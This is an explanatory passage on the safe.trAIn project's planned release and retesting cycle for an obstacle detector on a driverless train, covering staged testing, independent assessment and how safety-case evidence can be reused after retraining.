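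The paper sets out the cycle that the safe.trAIn project planned for its driverless regional train. It links three strands of work: the engineering of the train, the preparation of data and models, and the safety analysis. An updated detector goes through these steps:

1. The developers test the new model by itself on test images.
2. They combine it with the train's other software and run driving scenarios in simulation.
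3. They install it on the intended computer, connect the real sensors and test again.
4. The train carries the new version in shadow operation.
5. On a test track, the new version controls the brakes and other equipment.
6. An independent assessor reviews the updated safety case.
7. The train enters service, and monitoring collects unfamiliar scenes for the next round.

The tests in steps 1 to 5 supply evidence for the safety case. If a new model fails on the test images, the developers can revise the data or the design before anyone spends time on a track test. The order of the tests also limits danger, because the new version cannot move a train until it has passed in simulation and in shadow operation.

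The 2023 paper is a plan, and it does not settle which measurements in service would reveal unsafe behaviour, or how an assessor could reuse earlier results when only part of the system has changed. Without a way to reuse those results, every retraining could lead to a complete reassessment, and the process would hardly be faster than before.

The team can reduce retesting by recording which weights, threshold, camera, processor and site the evidence for each claim in the safety case depends on. After an update, the assessor can see which claims are no longer supported. If the team retrains the detector but keeps the same train, it needs to measure the miss rates again and run new trials of the complete system, but the measured braking distances and camera delays remain valid.
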